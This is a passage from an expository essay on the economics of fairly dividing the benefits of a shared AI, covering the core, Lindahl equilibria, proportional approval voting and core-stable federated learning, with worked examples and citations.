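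The most obvious objection to equal budgets is that people owned things before the AI arrived. Dworkin's survivors find an island that belongs to nobody, whereas the world's land, factories and computers have owners. Many people would regard reassigning this property as theft, even if the outcome were free of envy. People who consent to an AI cannot give it the right to redistribute what others own.

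One reply is that courts, legislatures and sometimes armies assigned existing property too. The law already decides what people may take with them when they leave a marriage, a company or a country, so it could do the same for people who leave an AI. This reply weakens the claim that present endowments are the only legitimate starting point, but it doesn't show that equal ones are better. Thomson interprets an endowment as a reference point for the final division, without assuming that its owner is entitled to do at least as well as they could by keeping it. He likewise avoids a common term for allocations that everyone prefers to equal division, because it suggests that people are entitled to an equal share, and they may not be.

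A second reply is to treat conflicting claims as a separate problem. In *Fair allocation of disputed properties*, Ju and Moreno-Ternero (2014) study economies in which people have claims on several goods and there may not be enough of each good to satisfy everyone. People can trade once somebody settles who owns what. This approach suits the output of an AI trained on billions of people's writing and run on a few companies' computers, since the writers, the companies and the general public can all claim part of it. Equal division would be one of several possible settlements.

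None of these replies gives a person with a strong outside option a reason to accept less. Someone must be able to enforce the assignment, and an authority with that power could also favour the rich. If a designer can't rely on such an authority, existing property remains the relevant endowment, whatever its moral standing.

### Unequal needs

Equal budgets can also be unfair to people who need more. Suppose everyone has 6 units of each good and the same tastes, but one person in ten has an illness whose treatment uses up 3 units of each. A healthy person gets a utility of 6 and a sick one only 3.

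Dworkin's answer was to add insurance, in the amount people would buy if they all had equal money and faced the same risk. Here, if everyone contributed 0.3 units of each good, there would be enough for all the treatments, and everyone would keep 5.7. This equals the average without insurance, so anyone who dislikes risk would prefer it to a one-in-ten chance of getting only 3.

Once people know who is sick, the healthy would do better to leave with their 6 units of each good. The insurance is stable only if the AI includes it in the assigned budgets (5.7 units of each good for each healthy person and 8.7 for each sick person) and people who leave can take no more than their assigned budget. Unequal needs therefore raise the question of enforcement again, this time between healthy and sick people who started with equal budgets.

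The envy test also needs adjusting, because a healthy person would want the sick person's larger budget. One can count health as part of what people compare, or use a test that allows for unequal budgets. *Competitive Equilibrium For Almost All Incomes* (2017) takes the second approach and shows that competitive equilibrium gives fairness guarantees in proportion to people's entitlements, so that someone with more than twice another's budget gets, in a precise sense, at least twice the other's bundle. The guarantees don't determine how large anyone's entitlement should be, which people with unequal needs are likely to argue about.

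It also matters whether a budget goes to a person or a family, because family members with different tastes share what they buy. *Fairness for Multi-Self Agents* (2018) gives examples of economies where some efficient allocations leave no individual envious, but no market equilibrium from equal endowments leads to one. Giving families budgets in proportion to their size doesn't solve the problem in general. A designer who gives each user's agent the same amount of currency would have to decide how to treat agents that act for households.

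### Unequal talents

Talent is harder to reassign than property. Suppose two people each have 12 hours, and an hour of work produces 3 units of a consumption good for the skilled person but 1 for the unskilled person. Each person's utility is the square root of the product of their leisure and consumption. They could each keep what they earn, or the AI could count the value of everyone's time as common wealth and divide it equally. Under equal division, the skilled person would have to buy back their own leisure at 3 units an hour. Some division between these two would leave neither person envying the other.

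| Rule | Skilled person | Unskilled person |
|---|---|---|
| Each keeps their own time | 6 hours of leisure, utility 10.4 | 6 hours of leisure, utility 6 |
| Equal budgets, including the value of time | 4 hours of leisure, utility 6.9 | 12 hours of leisure, utility 12 |
| No envy | 5.1 hours of leisure, utility 8.8 | 8.8 hours of leisure, utility 8.8 |

Under the second rule, both people consume 12 units of the good, but the skilled one does all the work. Dworkin rejected auctions of labour because he thought they would enslave the talented in this way. *Talent, Slavery and Envy in Dworkin's Equality of Resources* (2004) disputes this, and argues that Dworkin abandons the envy test here and so accepts an inequality between talented and untalented people that egalitarians can't justify. The no-envy rule can also conflict with efficiency. Thomson cites a result by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler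 that in economies with production, every efficient allocation may leave somebody envious when people differ in both their skills and their tastes.

Whatever the moral answer, people take their skills with them when they leave. If the skilled person works equally well outside, they can get 10.4 alone, so only the first rule is stable. An AI could sustain the no-envy division if leaving cut the skilled person's output by at least about 29%, for instance because their work depended on the shared AI.

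## One shared good paid for by contributions

Every good discussed so far has been private, meaning that if one person uses a unit of it, nobody else can. Much of what an AI does for everyone is instead what economists call a public good, which everyone receives in the same amount. All its users live with the same rules of conduct, a lower risk of disaster protects everybody, and anyone can read the research it publishes. Somebody still has to pay for these goods, so an AI can redistribute by charging some people more than others. In a large economy, the threat of departure often leaves a lot of room for redistribution when goods are public, though it leaves almost none when they are private.

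### Personal prices

In 1919, the Swedish economist Erik Lindahl proposed a counterpart of competitive equilibrium for public goods. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everyone gets the same amount of the good but faces a different price, whereas buyers in a market face the same price and choose different amounts. The personal prices add up to the full cost of a unit, and at these prices everyone wants the same amount.

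Suppose G units of a public good are worth 2√G to Ann and 6√G to Ben, and each unit costs 1. If each pays half the cost, Ann wants 4 units and Ben wants 36. Takahashi's *The Core Involving Public Goods Revisited* describes how a government could find the equilibrium by raising the share of whoever asks for more and lowering the other's. When Ann pays a quarter of the cost and Ben pays three quarters, both want 16 units, so Ann pays 4 and Ben pays 12.

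Ben pays more because the good is worth more to him, whether or not he is richer than Ann. Under Lindahl prices, the poor therefore pay less only if they value the good less in money terms.

### Why a Lindahl equilibrium is in the core

A coalition that leaves must now pay for its own public good out of its members' wealth, and gets nothing from what other people provide. Foley (1970) showed in *Lindahl's Solution and the Core of an Economy with Public Goods* that no coalition can block a Lindahl equilibrium under this rule. Conley (1992), in *Convergence Theorems on the Core of a Public Goods Economy*, describes Foley's method as treating a public good as a bundle of private ones. Producing a unit yields one copy for each person, and each person buys only their own copy. A Lindahl equilibrium is then an ordinary competitive equilibrium with more goods, so the usual proof that no coalition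 can block a competitive equilibrium applies.

We can also adapt that proof directly. Suppose a group leaves, produces G′ units of the public good, and makes every member better off. The members could not have afforded their new bundles at the equilibrium prices, so their total private consumption plus G′ times the sum of their personal prices exceeds the group's wealth. Everyone's personal prices add up to 1, the cost of a unit, and none is negative, so the members' prices add up to at most 1. Private consumption plus the full cost of G′ therefore also exceeds the group's wealth, and the group cannot carry out its plan.

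*A core-equilibrium convergence in a public goods economy* (Allouch, 2010) uses a similar argument for a more general model in which people also care about their own contributions.

The core can be so large because the members' prices fall short of the full cost. With private goods, a group's new bundles cost it exactly what its members would pay for them at market prices. With a public good, the members' personal prices cover only part of the cost, and outsiders pay the rest until the group leaves. If a group's prices add up to 1% of the cost of a unit, it has to pay the other 99% itself when it leaves.

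The proof fails if the good harms somebody, because that person's price is negative. Suppose the good is worth 6√G to Ben, but each unit harms Ann as much as losing half a unit of private consumption would. In the Lindahl equilibrium there are 4 units, and Ben pays 4 for production and 2 to compensate Ann, which leaves him a surplus of 6. He would do better alone, producing 9 units without compensating Ann, for a surplus of 9. A Lindahl equilibrium may therefore be unstable if some people dislike what the AI does for others.

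### A range that does not shrink

Suppose n identical people each value G units of a public good at 2√G, and each unit costs 1. A group of k people gets the largest surplus by producing k² units. These are worth 2k to each member, or 2k² in total, and cost k², so the surplus is k². A person acting alone gets a surplus of 1, and the whole population gets n².

For the whole population, the Lindahl price is 1/n per unit and the charge is n per person. The good is worth 2n to each person, so everyone has a surplus of n.

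The AI can charge one person much more than this. Someone who leaves alone gets 1, so they will stay as long as they pay no more than 2n − 1. The AI can also charge one person much less, but no less than 1. The other n − 1 people could get (n − 1)² without that person, so they must receive at least that much of the n², which leaves at most 2n − 1 for the one person. The AI can reach both limits because each person who joins a group adds more than the one before. If people join one at a time and each receives what they add, the first gets 1, the last gets 2n − 1, and no coalition can do better by leaving.

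| Number of people | Lindahl charge | Range for one person | Range for half the population, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 to 3 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 to 7 | 2 to 6 |
| 200 | 200 | 1 to 399 | 100 to 300 |
| 8 billion | 8 billion | 1 to nearly 16 billion | 4 billion to 12 billion |

The range for half the population is always 50% to 150% of the Lindahl charge. In the rich-and-poor economy, by contrast, adding a second pair of people removed most of the range.

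With four people, the same kind of coalition no longer works. Suppose the AI charges two of them 6 and the other two 2, which leaves surpluses of 2, 2, 6 and 6. In the private economy, the two overcharged people could leave with one of the others and stop paying for the fourth. Here those three have a total surplus of 10, but would have only 9 if they left. Leaving the fourth person out saves nothing, because that person did not use up any of the good, and the three lose that person's contribution of 2.

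A small group's threat is therefore weak. In units where the Lindahl charge is $100 a year, everyone gets $200 worth of the good, a surplus of $100 each. On its own, a group with a share s of the population could get a surplus of only $100 × s per member. One percent of humanity would get $1 each, so the AI could charge them $199 each. Half of humanity would get $50 each, so the AI could charge them up to $150 each and the other half $50 each. Only very large groups limit what the AI can do, and they are the hardest to organise.

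This example unrealistically assumes that people are rich enough to pay a charge that grows with the population. If each person's wealth were fixed as the population grew, nearly everyone would eventually spend everything on the public good in any efficient allocation. The core would then shrink after all, to this rather bleak outcome.

Buchholz and Peters (2007), in *The Edgeworth Conjecture in a Public Goods Economy*, show that the core can also stay large with more ordinary preferences. Their example has identical people with symmetric Cobb–Douglas preferences, which give equal weight to private consumption and the public good. For instance, each person might have 1 unit of wealth and a utility of x·G, where x is private consumption and G is the amount of the public good. In a Lindahl equilibrium, everyone spends half their wealth on the public good and keeps half.

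In the core of a two-person economy, either person can keep anything from 1/4 to 3/4, and the range for each type is the same when there are four billion copies of each. A departing group with a share s of the population can provide only s times as much of the public good. Keeping 1/2 and having s times as much of the good gives the same utility as keeping s/2 and having all of it, so the group's threat depends on its share of the population, not on the population's size. Takahashi gives a geometric argument that no division drops out of the core as an economy with a public good grows, which is right for these preferences, though not for all.

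Convergence has been known to fail since 1972, when Muench's *The core and the Lindahl equilibrium of an economy* described an economy with a continuum of people, as in Aumann's model, whose core contains allocations that are not Lindahl equilibria. Conley prefers replicas because quantities are hard to interpret in a continuum. If the public good is finite while each person's private consumption is infinitesimal, it is unclear which large finite economy the model describes.

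### How much the rich could pay

Suppose half the population earns $9,000 a year and the other half $3,000, the same ratio as the market outcome of 9 and 3. Everyone's utility is x·G^(1/9), so people want to spend a tenth of their income on the public good. The Lindahl charges are then $900 for a rich person and $300 for a poor one.

If all the rich left together, they would have three quarters of the money to spend on a public good of their own. To keep them, the AI must leave each rich person with at least $7,845 of private consumption. So it can charge each rich person about $1,155 and each poor person $45, and these charges are stable in a population of any size. For private goods, the corresponding transfer was about a ten-millionth of a dollar.

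The AI can relieve poor people of their share of the cost, but it cannot also pay them cash. Conley points out that if some people received a net payment, everyone else could expel them, keep the same public good and share the money. The cost of the public good therefore limits how much the AI can redistribute this way.

Buchholz, Haupt and Peters (2015), in *Equity as a Prerequisite for Stability of Cooperation*, connect stability with how fairly countries share the burden. They measure a country's sacrifice by how much of the public good it would give up to avoid contributing. If an efficient allocation is not in the core, some coalition of the countries with the largest sacrifices can block it. If the sacrifices are nearly equal, an efficient allocation is always in the core. When all countries have the same Cobb–Douglas preferences, equal sacrifice means that each pays the same share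 of its income.

Charges proportional to income can be unstable when tastes differ. In one example, two countries have equal incomes and a third has half as much, and only one of the rich countries cares strongly about the public good. If each country pays 32% of its income, the other rich country does better by leaving and spending 11% of its income to provide the good for itself. The poor country cares just as little about the good but cannot gain by leaving by itself, so the AI could keep both by giving a discount to the rich country only. The AI may have to charge rich people who care little about a shared good less than poor people would consider fair.

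### When the core does converge

Conley gives two conditions, each sufficient on its own, under which the core of a public-goods economy converges to the Lindahl equilibria. Convergence here means that in a large enough economy, nearly everyone pays close to their Lindahl charge.

The first condition is asymptotic satiation. As the amount of the public good grows, the private consumption someone would give up to double it, or to multiply it by any other number, must fall to zero. Conley gives the example of cable television, where someone with ten channels may pay a lot for ten more, but someone with a thousand will hardly notice another thousand. Under this condition, a large group can leave and produce a smaller public good that is almost as useful, so the AI cannot overcharge the group.

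Conley also proves that Lindahl charges fall towards zero under this condition, so the AI loses its freedom only when the charges are close to zero. Suppose a set of rules is worth $10 a year to each of eight billion people and costs $1 billion a year to maintain. The Lindahl charge is then 12.5 cents per person a year. The AI could still charge 100 million people $10 each and everyone else nothing, because those 100 million would gain nothing by paying for the rules themselves. But those people are only 1.25% of the population, and that share shrinks as the population grows.

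The second condition, strict nonsatiation, is that an extra unit of the public good is always worth at least some fixed positive amount of private consumption. In a large economy, people then spend almost everything on the public good, as Lindahl equilibrium also requires. Conley suggests that members of utopian communities might have such preferences but that most people do not.

A value of 2√G meets neither condition, because doubling the good is worth more as its quantity grows, while the value of one more unit approaches zero. With Cobb–Douglas preferences, doubling the good is always worth the same share of a person's private consumption. Citing a companion paper, Conley reports that both conditions fail for almost all preferences, so the core typically does not converge.

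I think asymptotic satiation is quite plausible for a common code of conduct. The cost of writing one is largely fixed, the AI can apply it to another billion people at little extra cost, and people don't want twice as many rules. For safety, satiation may hold in the limit but not yet, because people could value each halving of the risk of disaster highly for a long time before the risk is so small that halving it again is worth little. Satiation is least plausible for published research, where doubling the effort could keep producing valuable cures. An AI would therefore have the most freedom to redistribute when it charges for research. This model does not describe disputes about what a rule should contain, as opposed to how much to spend on it.

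### Dividing by average contribution

The Shapley value is another way to divide the surplus, giving each person the average of what they add to the groups they might join. Gardner, in *Shapley Value And Lindahl Equilibrium For An Economy With A Public Good*, notes that in a continuum economy without public goods, competitive equilibrium, the core and the Shapley value all lead to the same allocation. In such an economy, designers can agree on an allocation whether they want market outcomes, stability or rewards for contributions.

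In the example with n identical people, the kth person to join adds k² − (k − 1)² = 2k − 1. The average over all positions, which is the Shapley value, is n, the same as each person's surplus in the Lindahl equilibrium. But *Core and value for a public-goods economy* (Aumann, Gardner and Rosenthal, 1977) presents an economy with a public good and a continuum of people in which the Shapley value is not in the core. An AI that rewarded people for what they add on average could therefore give some group a reason to leave.

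### What the others do after a split

All these results assume that leavers get nothing from the people who stay. That assumption is reasonable for a rule that applies only to users of the shared AI, but doubtful for published research, which leavers could still read, and for safety measures that protect everyone.

In the example with a value of 2√G, the table shows what happens if one person leaves a population of at least three.

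| What the people who stay do | What the leaver gets | Which charges are stable |
|---|---|---|
| Provide nothing that the leaver can use | 1 | 1 to 2n − 1 |
| Each decide separately how much to contribute | Between 1 and 2 | Almost the same range |
| Go on cooperating, and the leaver benefits for free | 2(n − 1) | None |

In the last case, nobody accepts a surplus below 2(n − 1), but the average surplus is only n, so the core is empty. A person could also get 2(n − 1) without leaving, by falsely claiming to have no use for the good and so paying nothing. The core does not account for this because its definition assumes that everyone's preferences are known.

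Giving leavers only partial access is less damaging. If they can use a fraction f of what the others still provide, someone who leaves alone gets 2√f·(n − 1). In a large population, this is less than n as long as f is below about a quarter, and larger groups cannot gain either. The AI could therefore keep equal charges stable by reserving about three quarters of the benefit for those who pay. For research, this would mean keeping knowledge secret from leavers even though it costs nothing to share. If the AI doesn't restrict access in this way, somebody has to enforce the charges.

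Buchholz and colleagues compare three versions of the core. In the α-core, a group blocks an allocation only if it can gain no matter what outsiders do. The β-core changes the order in which the group and the outsiders choose, but gives the same result when the worst outsiders can do is contribute nothing. In the γ-core, outsiders respond separately and in their own interest. They might contribute something, so leaving is at least as attractive as in the α-core, and the γ-core can be smaller. If the group that leaves provides enough of the good itself, outsiders contribute nothing and all three versions give the same result.

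The choice matters much more when outsiders can do harm. *An Economic Approach to Social Choice II* (Bergstrom and Rader, 1978) gives an example with two people who each enjoy an activity that the other dislikes. Each person's utility is the amount of their own activity minus half the square of the other's. In the Lindahl equilibrium, each chooses an activity level of 1 and has a utility of 1/2.

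If each person can go as far as 3, someone who refuses to cooperate can be sure of only 3 − 4.5 = −1.5. The α-core includes every efficient outcome that gives both people at least that much, and some of these leave one of them worse off than if neither did anything. If the second person can go only as far as 2, the first can be sure of 3 − 2 = 1. The Lindahl equilibrium gives the first person only half that utility, so it is not in the α-core. A group that could run a harmful AI might use the same kind of threat to demand a larger share. Bergstrom and Rader prove that the Lindahl equilibrium is in the core if coalitions cannot harm each other.

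The core can also be empty, as Shubik and Wooders (1983) note in *Approximate Cores of Replica Games and Economies*, citing counterexamples that Shapley and Shubik found in 1969. Suppose three people each have a bag of rubbish and can dump it in somebody else's yard. However the three bags are divided, some pair ends up with at least two of them. That pair could instead dump both their own bags on the third person and receive only one in return, so no division is stable.

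### People who care about the poor

We have so far assumed that the rich care only about what they themselves receive. In the 1969 article "Pareto Optimal Redistribution", the economists Harold Hochman and James Rodgers argued that redistribution can benefit everyone if the rich want the poor to be better off. Relieving poverty is then a public good among the rich, since each of them benefits no matter who pays.

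In the rich-and-poor economy, suppose a rich person's well-being is their own utility plus 4 times the natural logarithm of the average utility of the poor. At the market outcome of 9 for the rich and 3 for the poor, a rich person's well-being is about 13.39. If every rich person gives up 1 unit, the outcome is 8 and 4, and their well-being rises to 13.55. The poor gain too, so this redistribution is a Pareto improvement. Full equality would leave the rich worse off than the market outcome, with a well-being of 13.17.

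With one rich and one poor person, the rich person would make the gift voluntarily. With four billion such pairs, if only one rich person gave 1 unit, the average utility of the poor would rise by a quarter of a billionth, so nobody would give anything. The rich would all support an agreement under which everyone gives, but each would prefer not to give while the others did.

This agreement is not stable either. A rich person who leaves alone gets 8.49 instead of 8 and still enjoys knowing that the poor are better off. Small groups can undo smaller transfers, just as they can in an economy without altruism. If all the rich left together, the poor would have a utility of 0, which the rich would hate. Altruism therefore deters large groups from leaving but does little to deter small ones.

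Peter Hammond, Mamoru Kaneko and Myrna Wooders proved a general result about such cases in 1989. Their model has a continuum of people, and only finite groups can form coalitions. It allows what they call widespread externalities, meaning that people can care about the overall distribution of goods but no finite group can change it. The allocations that no finite group can block are then exactly the competitive equilibria.

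In the example, 9 and 3 is the only outcome that no small group would block, although everyone would prefer 8 and 4. If the whole population could also act together, it would block 9 and 3 in favour of 8 and 4, so no outcome would be stable. In this setting, blocking by small groups leads to the market outcome even when that outcome is inefficient.

The result depends on leavers expecting the transfers to continue without them. If one departure ended all transfers, a rich person who left would have at most 9 + 4 ln 3, or about 13.39, instead of 13.55, and would stay. An AI could announce such a policy, but few people would believe that it would make four billion poor people worse off because one rich person left. An exit charge as large as the transfer would be more credible, but it requires someone who can collect it.

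People may also enjoy giving for its own sake, which economists call a warm glow. Allouch assumes that once other people give enough, a person cares only about their own gift and their private consumption. Under this and some further assumptions, the core shrinks to an equilibrium in which giving works much like buying an ordinary good. People can keep giving even in a large population because a donor who stops loses the satisfaction of giving, whatever everyone else does. An AI that relied on voluntary redistribution could therefore count on the amount people like to give, but not on the larger amount they would agree to if everyone had to pay.

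## One shared decision with equal shares of influence

People may disagree about what an AI's rules should say even if nobody has to pay for them. Suppose humanity has to choose ten rules for a shared AI from a long list of proposals. A group has no obvious claim to decide more of the rules because it owns land or factories, but it might have one if it has more people. Arguably, a group with 30% of the population should decide about three of the ten.

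### The proportional core

In 2017 Haris Aziz and several co-authors turned this idea into a version of the core for elections. Each voter approves of some items on a list, and together the voters choose k items. Each voter wants the choice to include as many items they approve of as possible. A group with at least t/k of the voters may propose t items of its own. It blocks the choice if every member approves of more items in the proposal than in the choice. The proportional core contains the choices that no group can block.

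Suppose 100 voters choose ten rules. A bloc of 70 approves of one set of rules and a bloc of 30 approves of a completely different set, and each set contains at least ten rules. If the larger bloc gets eight rules and the smaller one gets two, the 30 voters can block by proposing three of their own. If the split is 6–4, the 70 voters can block by proposing seven of theirs.

At 7–3, neither bloc can propose more of its own rules than it already has. A mixed group would need at least eight of the larger bloc's rules and four of the smaller bloc's to make all its members better off, but there are only ten places. So only a 7–3 split is stable. Choosing the ten rules with the most approvals would instead give the larger bloc all ten.

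When the numbers do not divide evenly, more than one split can be in the core. With ten places and blocs of 65 and 35 voters, both 6–4 and 7–3 are stable, because the 65 voters can propose only six rules and the 35 only three. Rounding also hurts small minorities, because a group with less than a tenth of the voters cannot propose any rules. So 700 million people out of eight billion might get no rule they approve of, although they could claim eight if there were a hundred places.

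### Why a larger population changes nothing

In the rich-and-poor economy, adding people made almost every transfer unstable. Here, replacing each voter with the same number of identical copies doesn't affect stability. *On the Edge of Core (Non-)Emptiness* (Berker, Tewolde and colleagues, 2025) credits this observation to Lirong Xia.

To prove it, take any choice W and any proposal T with t items, and let s be the number of voters, out of n, who prefer T to W. These s voters are the largest group that could block W with T, and they can do so exactly when s/n is at least t/k. Now replace each voter with r identical copies. Copies have the same preferences, so rs of the rn voters now prefer T. That fraction is still s/n, and t and k have not changed, so T blocks W in the larger population exactly when it did in the smaller one.

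The result differs from Debreu and Scarf's because a group here gains nothing by leaving people out. In the private economy, the rich could gain by leaving with all but one of the poor, because they no longer had to make a transfer to the person left out. In a vote, a group that leaves out a supporter only reduces its share of the decision. The stable split is still 7–3 if the 100 voters become eight billion.

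### Imaginary payments that show a choice is stable

For a long time nobody knew whether the proportional core could be empty. *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections* (Becker, Greger and Peters, preprint, September 2026) proves that the core is never empty when voters either approve or disapprove of each item.

Their proof gives each voter an imaginary budget of 1. The voter pays some of it to chosen items they approve of and keeps the rest as a reserve. Let q = n/k, the number of voters a group needs for each item it proposes. The payments must meet four conditions:

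- **P1:** Each voter's payments and reserve add up to 1.
- **P2:** Each voter's reserve is at least as large as any single payment they make.
- **P3:** For every item left out, the reserves of the voters who approve of it add up to less than q.
- **P4:** Every chosen item receives at most q.

In the example, q is 10, and a 7–3 split meets all four conditions. Each of the 70 voters can contribute 1/8 to each of their seven rules and keep 1/8. Each of those rules then receives 70/8 = 8.75, and the supporters of any similar rule that was left out also have 8.75 in reserve. The other 30 voters can contribute 1/4 to each of their three rules and keep 1/4, so the corresponding totals are 7.5.

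At 8–2, they cannot all hold. Each of the 30 voters can pay for only two rules and must keep in reserve at least as much as they pay for either, so each keeps at least 1/3. Together they keep at least 10, which is enough to claim a third rule.

To see why the conditions prevent blocking, suppose a group S wants to replace the choice W with its own proposal T. Let each member pay their old amount to any item in T that was already in W, and their full reserve to any new item they approve of. Each member approves of more items in T than in W, so they gain a new approved item for each one they lose, plus at least one extra. By P2, they pay at least as much for each new item as they paid for the one it replaces. They also pay their full reserve for the extra item, so by P1 each member pays at least 1 in total. Together, the members of S therefore pay at least |S| for T.

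But P4 limits each old item in T to at most q, and P3 keeps each new item below q. T contains at least one new item, so T as a whole receives less than q times the number of items in it. The group therefore has fewer members than it needs to propose T, so it cannot block.

Becker and colleagues prove a stronger property, called core+, which also rules out blocking groups in which voters take part fractionally and propose fractions of items. A choice has this property exactly when some set of payments meets all four conditions, and a linear program can check this efficiently. But checking whether a choice is in the ordinary proportional core is coNP-complete, so there is probably no efficient method that works in every case.

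### A rule that always finds a stable choice

The Danish mathematician Thorvald Thiele proposed proportional approval voting in 1895. A voter who approves of u items in a possible set adds 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/u to that set's score, and the rule picks the set with the highest score. This favours voters who so far have few of their approved items in the set.

If each voter divides their budget equally between their approved items and their reserve, the winning choice satisfies P1 to P3 but can still violate P4. *Core Existence in Approval-Based Committee Elections with up to Seven Voter Types* (Becker, Greger and Peters, 2026), an earlier paper, gives an example with three voters and 18 places. Two voters approve of the same ten items, and each also approves of one item that the other does not. The third voter approves of eight other items.

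Thiele's rule picks the ten shared items and all eight of the third voter's. The first two voters make up two thirds of the electorate, so they can propose 12 items. If they took the ten shared items and their two separate ones, each would get 11 instead of 10. Under equal payments, each shared item receives 2/11 from the two voters, which is more than q = 1/6, so the rule in effect overcharges them for the items they share.

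The new rule, called the harmonic entropy rule, builds the limit on payments into the score. For each possible choice, it considers all payments that meet P1, P2 and P4, and scores each voter higher the more evenly they divide their budget. An even division between u items and a reserve scores the same as in Thiele's rule, and an uneven one scores less.

To calculate the score of an uneven division, we add another item to the voter's budget. We lower the largest amounts to a common level and use what this frees to give the new item the same amount. By definition, this step raises the score by the size of the voter's reserve before the step. Repeating it eventually makes the division even. We know the score of an even division, so we subtract the increases to get the original score. For example, a voter who keeps 2/3 in reserve and puts 1/3 on one item reaches an even three-way division in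 one step. That division scores 1.5, so the original scores 1.5 − 2/3, or about 0.83. An even division between one item and a reserve would score 1.

The rule selects the choice with the highest total score. The proof that this choice also satisfies P3 is an exchange argument:

1. Suppose P3 fails, so the supporters of some item that was left out have reserves of at least q. Add that item, and let its supporters rebalance their budgets as above. The total score rises by the sum of their old reserves. If the new item would receive more than q, a mixture of the old and new payments brings it down to q, and the score still rises by at least q.
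2. There are now k + 1 items, one too many. Let voters spend their reserves on approved items that have not reached the limit q. All voters together have only n to spend, so some item receives at most n/(k + 1).
3. Remove that item, and let its supporters keep what they paid for it as their new reserve. For suitably chosen payments, the score falls by exactly that amount, which is at most n/(k + 1).

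Since q = n/k is larger than n/(k + 1), the exchange raises the total. This is impossible if the original choice had the highest score, so P3 must hold. In the two-bloc example, moving from 8–2 to 7–3 gains 30 × 1/3 = 10 and loses 70 × 1/8 = 8.75.

The same argument yields an efficient algorithm. It starts with any k items and exchanges one at a time, as long as each exchange raises the score by at least a certain minimum. The maximum score and this minimum both grow in proportion to the number of voters, so the limit on exchanges depends only on k. With ten places, the algorithm makes at most 644 exchanges, whether there are a hundred voters or eight billion. Any choice that no single exchange improves by that minimum is already stable, so the algorithm avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the choice with the highest score.

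Becker and colleagues report that OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra found the rule and the proof in a long interactive session, and that they then verified and rewrote the argument. They also report that the existence theorem for the version described here, in which a group needs t/k of the voters, has been checked in Lean, a program that verifies every step of a formal proof. They prove existence even when a group needs only slightly more than t/(k + 1) of the voters, but do not report a Lean check of that result or of the algorithm's running time.

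Earlier results had come close. Some found choices that only groups 16 times the normal size could block, and later work lowered that factor to 3.65 and then 2. Others found exact solutions for up to eight places or up to seven different sets of approvals.

### When some items matter more than others

Someone may approve of two rules but care much more about one of them. Once people can express this, the proportional core can be empty.

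Suppose six voters fill three places. Three of them care only about items A, B and C, and rank them A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B. The other three rank D, E and F in the same circular way. One of these trios gets at most one of its items. If it gets only A, two of its members prefer C. They are a third of the voters, so they can block the outcome by proposing C. Two members can also block if the trio gets only B, only C or none of its items.

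For such preferences, researchers look for choices that only larger groups could block. *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting* (Song and Nguyen, 2026) adapts Lindahl's personal prices to voters who can only rank outcomes, and shows that some choice always exists that no group could block unless it had more than 6.24 times the normal number of members. The previous factor was 32. Nobody can guarantee a factor below 2 in general, so the best possible factor is between 2 and 6.24.

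A factor of 6.24 is a weak guarantee for minorities. With ten places, even a group with 60% of the voters could not be sure of a single item, because it would need more than 62.4%. A lottery can do better. One of Song and Nguyen's lotteries protects each voter with a probability of at least 95%, and a group of protected voters would need to be four times the normal size to block.

Another approach is to look for a suitable version of core+. *Robust Proportionality Axioms for Additive Utilities* (Skowron, 2026) extends core+ to numerical scores and to items with different costs. Supporters share an item's cost in proportion to how much they value it. For an AI, the costs could represent the computing power that projects need.

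### Training one model together

Machine-learning researchers have applied similar ideas to federated learning, in which several organisations train one model without sharing their data. Hospitals might do this because each has too few patients to train a good model alone. Their data differ, so a model that works well for one hospital may work badly for another, and some hospitals might prefer to train their own.

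Chaudhury, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness in Federated Learning via Core-Stability*, measure a participant's utility as a constant M minus the model's average error on that participant's data. A model is core-stable if no group S of the n participants can find another model that satisfies

(|S|/n) · (utility from the other model) ≥ (utility from the shared model)

for all its members, with a strict inequality for at least one. Two participants out of three would therefore need a model that was at least 1.5 times as good for both. Someone acting alone would need one more than three times as good.

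A core-stable model exists if small changes to the model cause only small changes in utility, and if the best models for any weighted sum of utilities form a convex set. The proof uses Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. If utilities are also concave, as they are for linear and logistic regression, maximising the product of everyone's utilities gives a core-stable model.

At the maximum, switching to any other model multiplies people's utilities by factors that add up to at most n. If a group S could block, each member's factor would be at least n/|S|, and at least one would be larger. The group's factors alone would then add up to more than n, so no group can block.

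Neural networks are not concave in this sense. For them, Chaudhury and colleagues guarantee only that no group strongly prefers a model whose parameters are close to those of the shared one. The guarantee does not cover a very different network that a group might train from scratch.

Their training method, CoreFed, gives more weight to participants whose utility is low. They compared it with FedAvg, the standard method, which averages the participants' models. They tested both on census data, handwritten digits (MNIST) and small photographs (CIFAR-10).

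| Experiment | Lowest utility, FedAvg → CoreFed | Average utility, FedAvg → CoreFed |
|---|---|---|
| Census data, 3 participants | 0.77 → 0.90 | 1.61 → 1.68 |
| Digits, 3 participants | 0.29 → 0.36 | 0.52 → 0.56 |
| Photographs, 3 participants | 0.51 → 0.71 | 0.84 → 0.93 |
| Photographs, larger network | 0.25 → 1.63 | 2.35 → 2.71 |
| Photographs, two participants with noisy data | 1.42 → 1.95 | 2.67 → 2.83 |
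| Photographs, 10 participants | 1.15 → 1.42 | 2.52 → 2.55 |

CoreFed helped the worst-off participant in every experiment, usually while leaving someone else slightly worse off. But the experiments do not show that its models were core-stable, because Chaudhury and colleagues checked only that no group would block in favour of FedAvg's model. With three participants there are only seven possible groups, so they could have trained a model for each one and checked whether its members would leave.

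The definition also depends on M. If M is 1, reducing an error from 0.5 to 0.1 raises utility from 0.5 to 0.9, a factor of 1.8. If M is 3, the same reduction raises utility from 2.5 to 2.9, a factor of 1.16. With the same models and data, two participants out of three would block in the first case but not in the second. In the theory, M is just above the worst possible error, while the experiments used 1 and 3, based on training statistics.

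I also doubt that |S|/n describes what leavers would lose. It has the same role as leavers' productivity in the economy where groups may lose the AI, but here it depends only on the size of the group. Two hospitals with most of the useful data might lose almost nothing by leaving a hundred small clinics, while the clinics could lose a lot. To predict whether groups would leave, a designer would have to measure what each group would lose.

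In 2024 Chaudhury and others applied a different concept, the proportional veto core, to federated learning. This concept uses only each participant's ranking of the possible models, so the choice of M no longer matters.

### Vetoes in proportion to size

In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) apply the veto core to an AI that acts for people with different goals. The AI moves between situations and takes an action in each, with probabilities set by its policy. The situations and actions are the same for everyone, but each person has their own reward function, which scores the results.

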